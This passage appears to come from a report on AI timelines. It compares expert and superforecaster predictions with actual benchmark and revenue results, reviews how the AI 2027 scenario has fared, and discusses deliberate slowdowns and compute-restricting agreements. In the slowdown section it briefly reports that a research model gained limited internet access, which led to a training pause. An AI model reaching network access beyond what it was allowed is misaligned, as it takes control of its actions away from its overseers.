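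Anthropic's doubled pace in 2026 is evidence against the smaller part of his prediction. But he had warned that time horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on each task, and a benchmark that ignores cost wouldn't show that spending. He also expected RL to help mainly with skills that a computer can check, and METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. His argument is more convincing for costly work and work that is hard to check than for coding. Even so, cost could limit developers less than he expected, because the price of a given level of capability is falling.

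### Surveys

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was before 2029, defined as effective compute growing as much in two years as it had from 2018 through 2023. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to start growing much faster and that post-training, which includes RL, was the part most likely to speed up.

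METR also asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose to only 20.5%. The experts gave the acceleration a better than even chance only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. METR calls the results suggestive, since the groups were tiny and some answers differed by orders of magnitude.

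The 20% and 8% forecasts are out of date because they predate the acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's pace in 2026 was already, very roughly, nearly four times the industry's pace before the spring of 2024. If that pace lasted two years, it might satisfy the survey's condition, although the condition is about effective compute and the fourfold figure comes from capability scores.

A larger panel called LEAP, which the same institute runs, has asked experts, superforecasters and the public about specific results instead of the overall pace. Todd, who took part, compared some of its forecasts with what happened:

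| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most participants) | reached in April 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most participants'.

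### Who has been right so far

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions to compare with actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. Some of the change comes from new data, but the estimate also depends on how they average the predictions. In February, grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

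The scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. It had AI scoring 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than in the scenario, though its revenue was slightly higher. By September 2026 the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

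In February the group judged that AI was speeding up research less than *AI 2027* had predicted. By November it estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's effect may have grown that much in nine months, but at least part of the jump could come from a change in evidence, because the February figure came from the group's own estimates and the November one from METR's assessment.

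Progress at 65% to 90% of the scenario's pace is a good result for the forecast, because the scenario describes a fast outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggests reading it as faster than roughly 80% of possible outcomes. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario came out.

The group has since moved its forecasts later, then earlier. In December 2025 its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less speed-up from partly automated research. If METR is right about Anthropic, that expectation was mistaken. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude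 Opus 4.6, judged that an 80% time horizon of one year would be enough to automate coding, where he had previously required three years. With the time horizon doubling every four months, that change alone accounts for about six months of the shift.

Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public did so the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI was solving major open problems by October 2026.

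Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Respondents to a separate survey predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The heads of AI companies also tended to expect advances too soon. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

He attributes many of the slow forecasts, including his own, to doubt that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. That is a reason to take the 2026 trend seriously as a starting point for 2027. But the forecasts covered a period when compute was still growing fast, so they don't show how progress will respond to slower compute growth.

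### Deliberate slowdowns

The August update assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Allowing for a possible slowdown lowers the probabilities. For example, if SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 48%.

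OpenAI has already stopped work on its most capable models for short periods. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Even if all research had stopped both times, OpenAI would have lost less than four weeks. The pauses make further interruptions more likely, but ones of that length would barely change a forecast for 2027.

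A longer slowdown would probably need several developers to agree, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. Anthropic says its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano has called for a pause until developers have much better alignment and security.

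The effect would depend on what the agreement limited. Tadepalli argues that his analysis favours restricting the compute that companies use for research. According to Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute would otherwise grow fivefold in a year, freezing it would make algorithmic progress about half as fast after that year. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, with an elasticity of 0.5, a company with a tenfold uplift would lose nearly 80% of its speed. If the agreement limited only the size of training runs, companies could move training chips to experiments, and faster algorithmic progress could then make up for part of the lost training compute.
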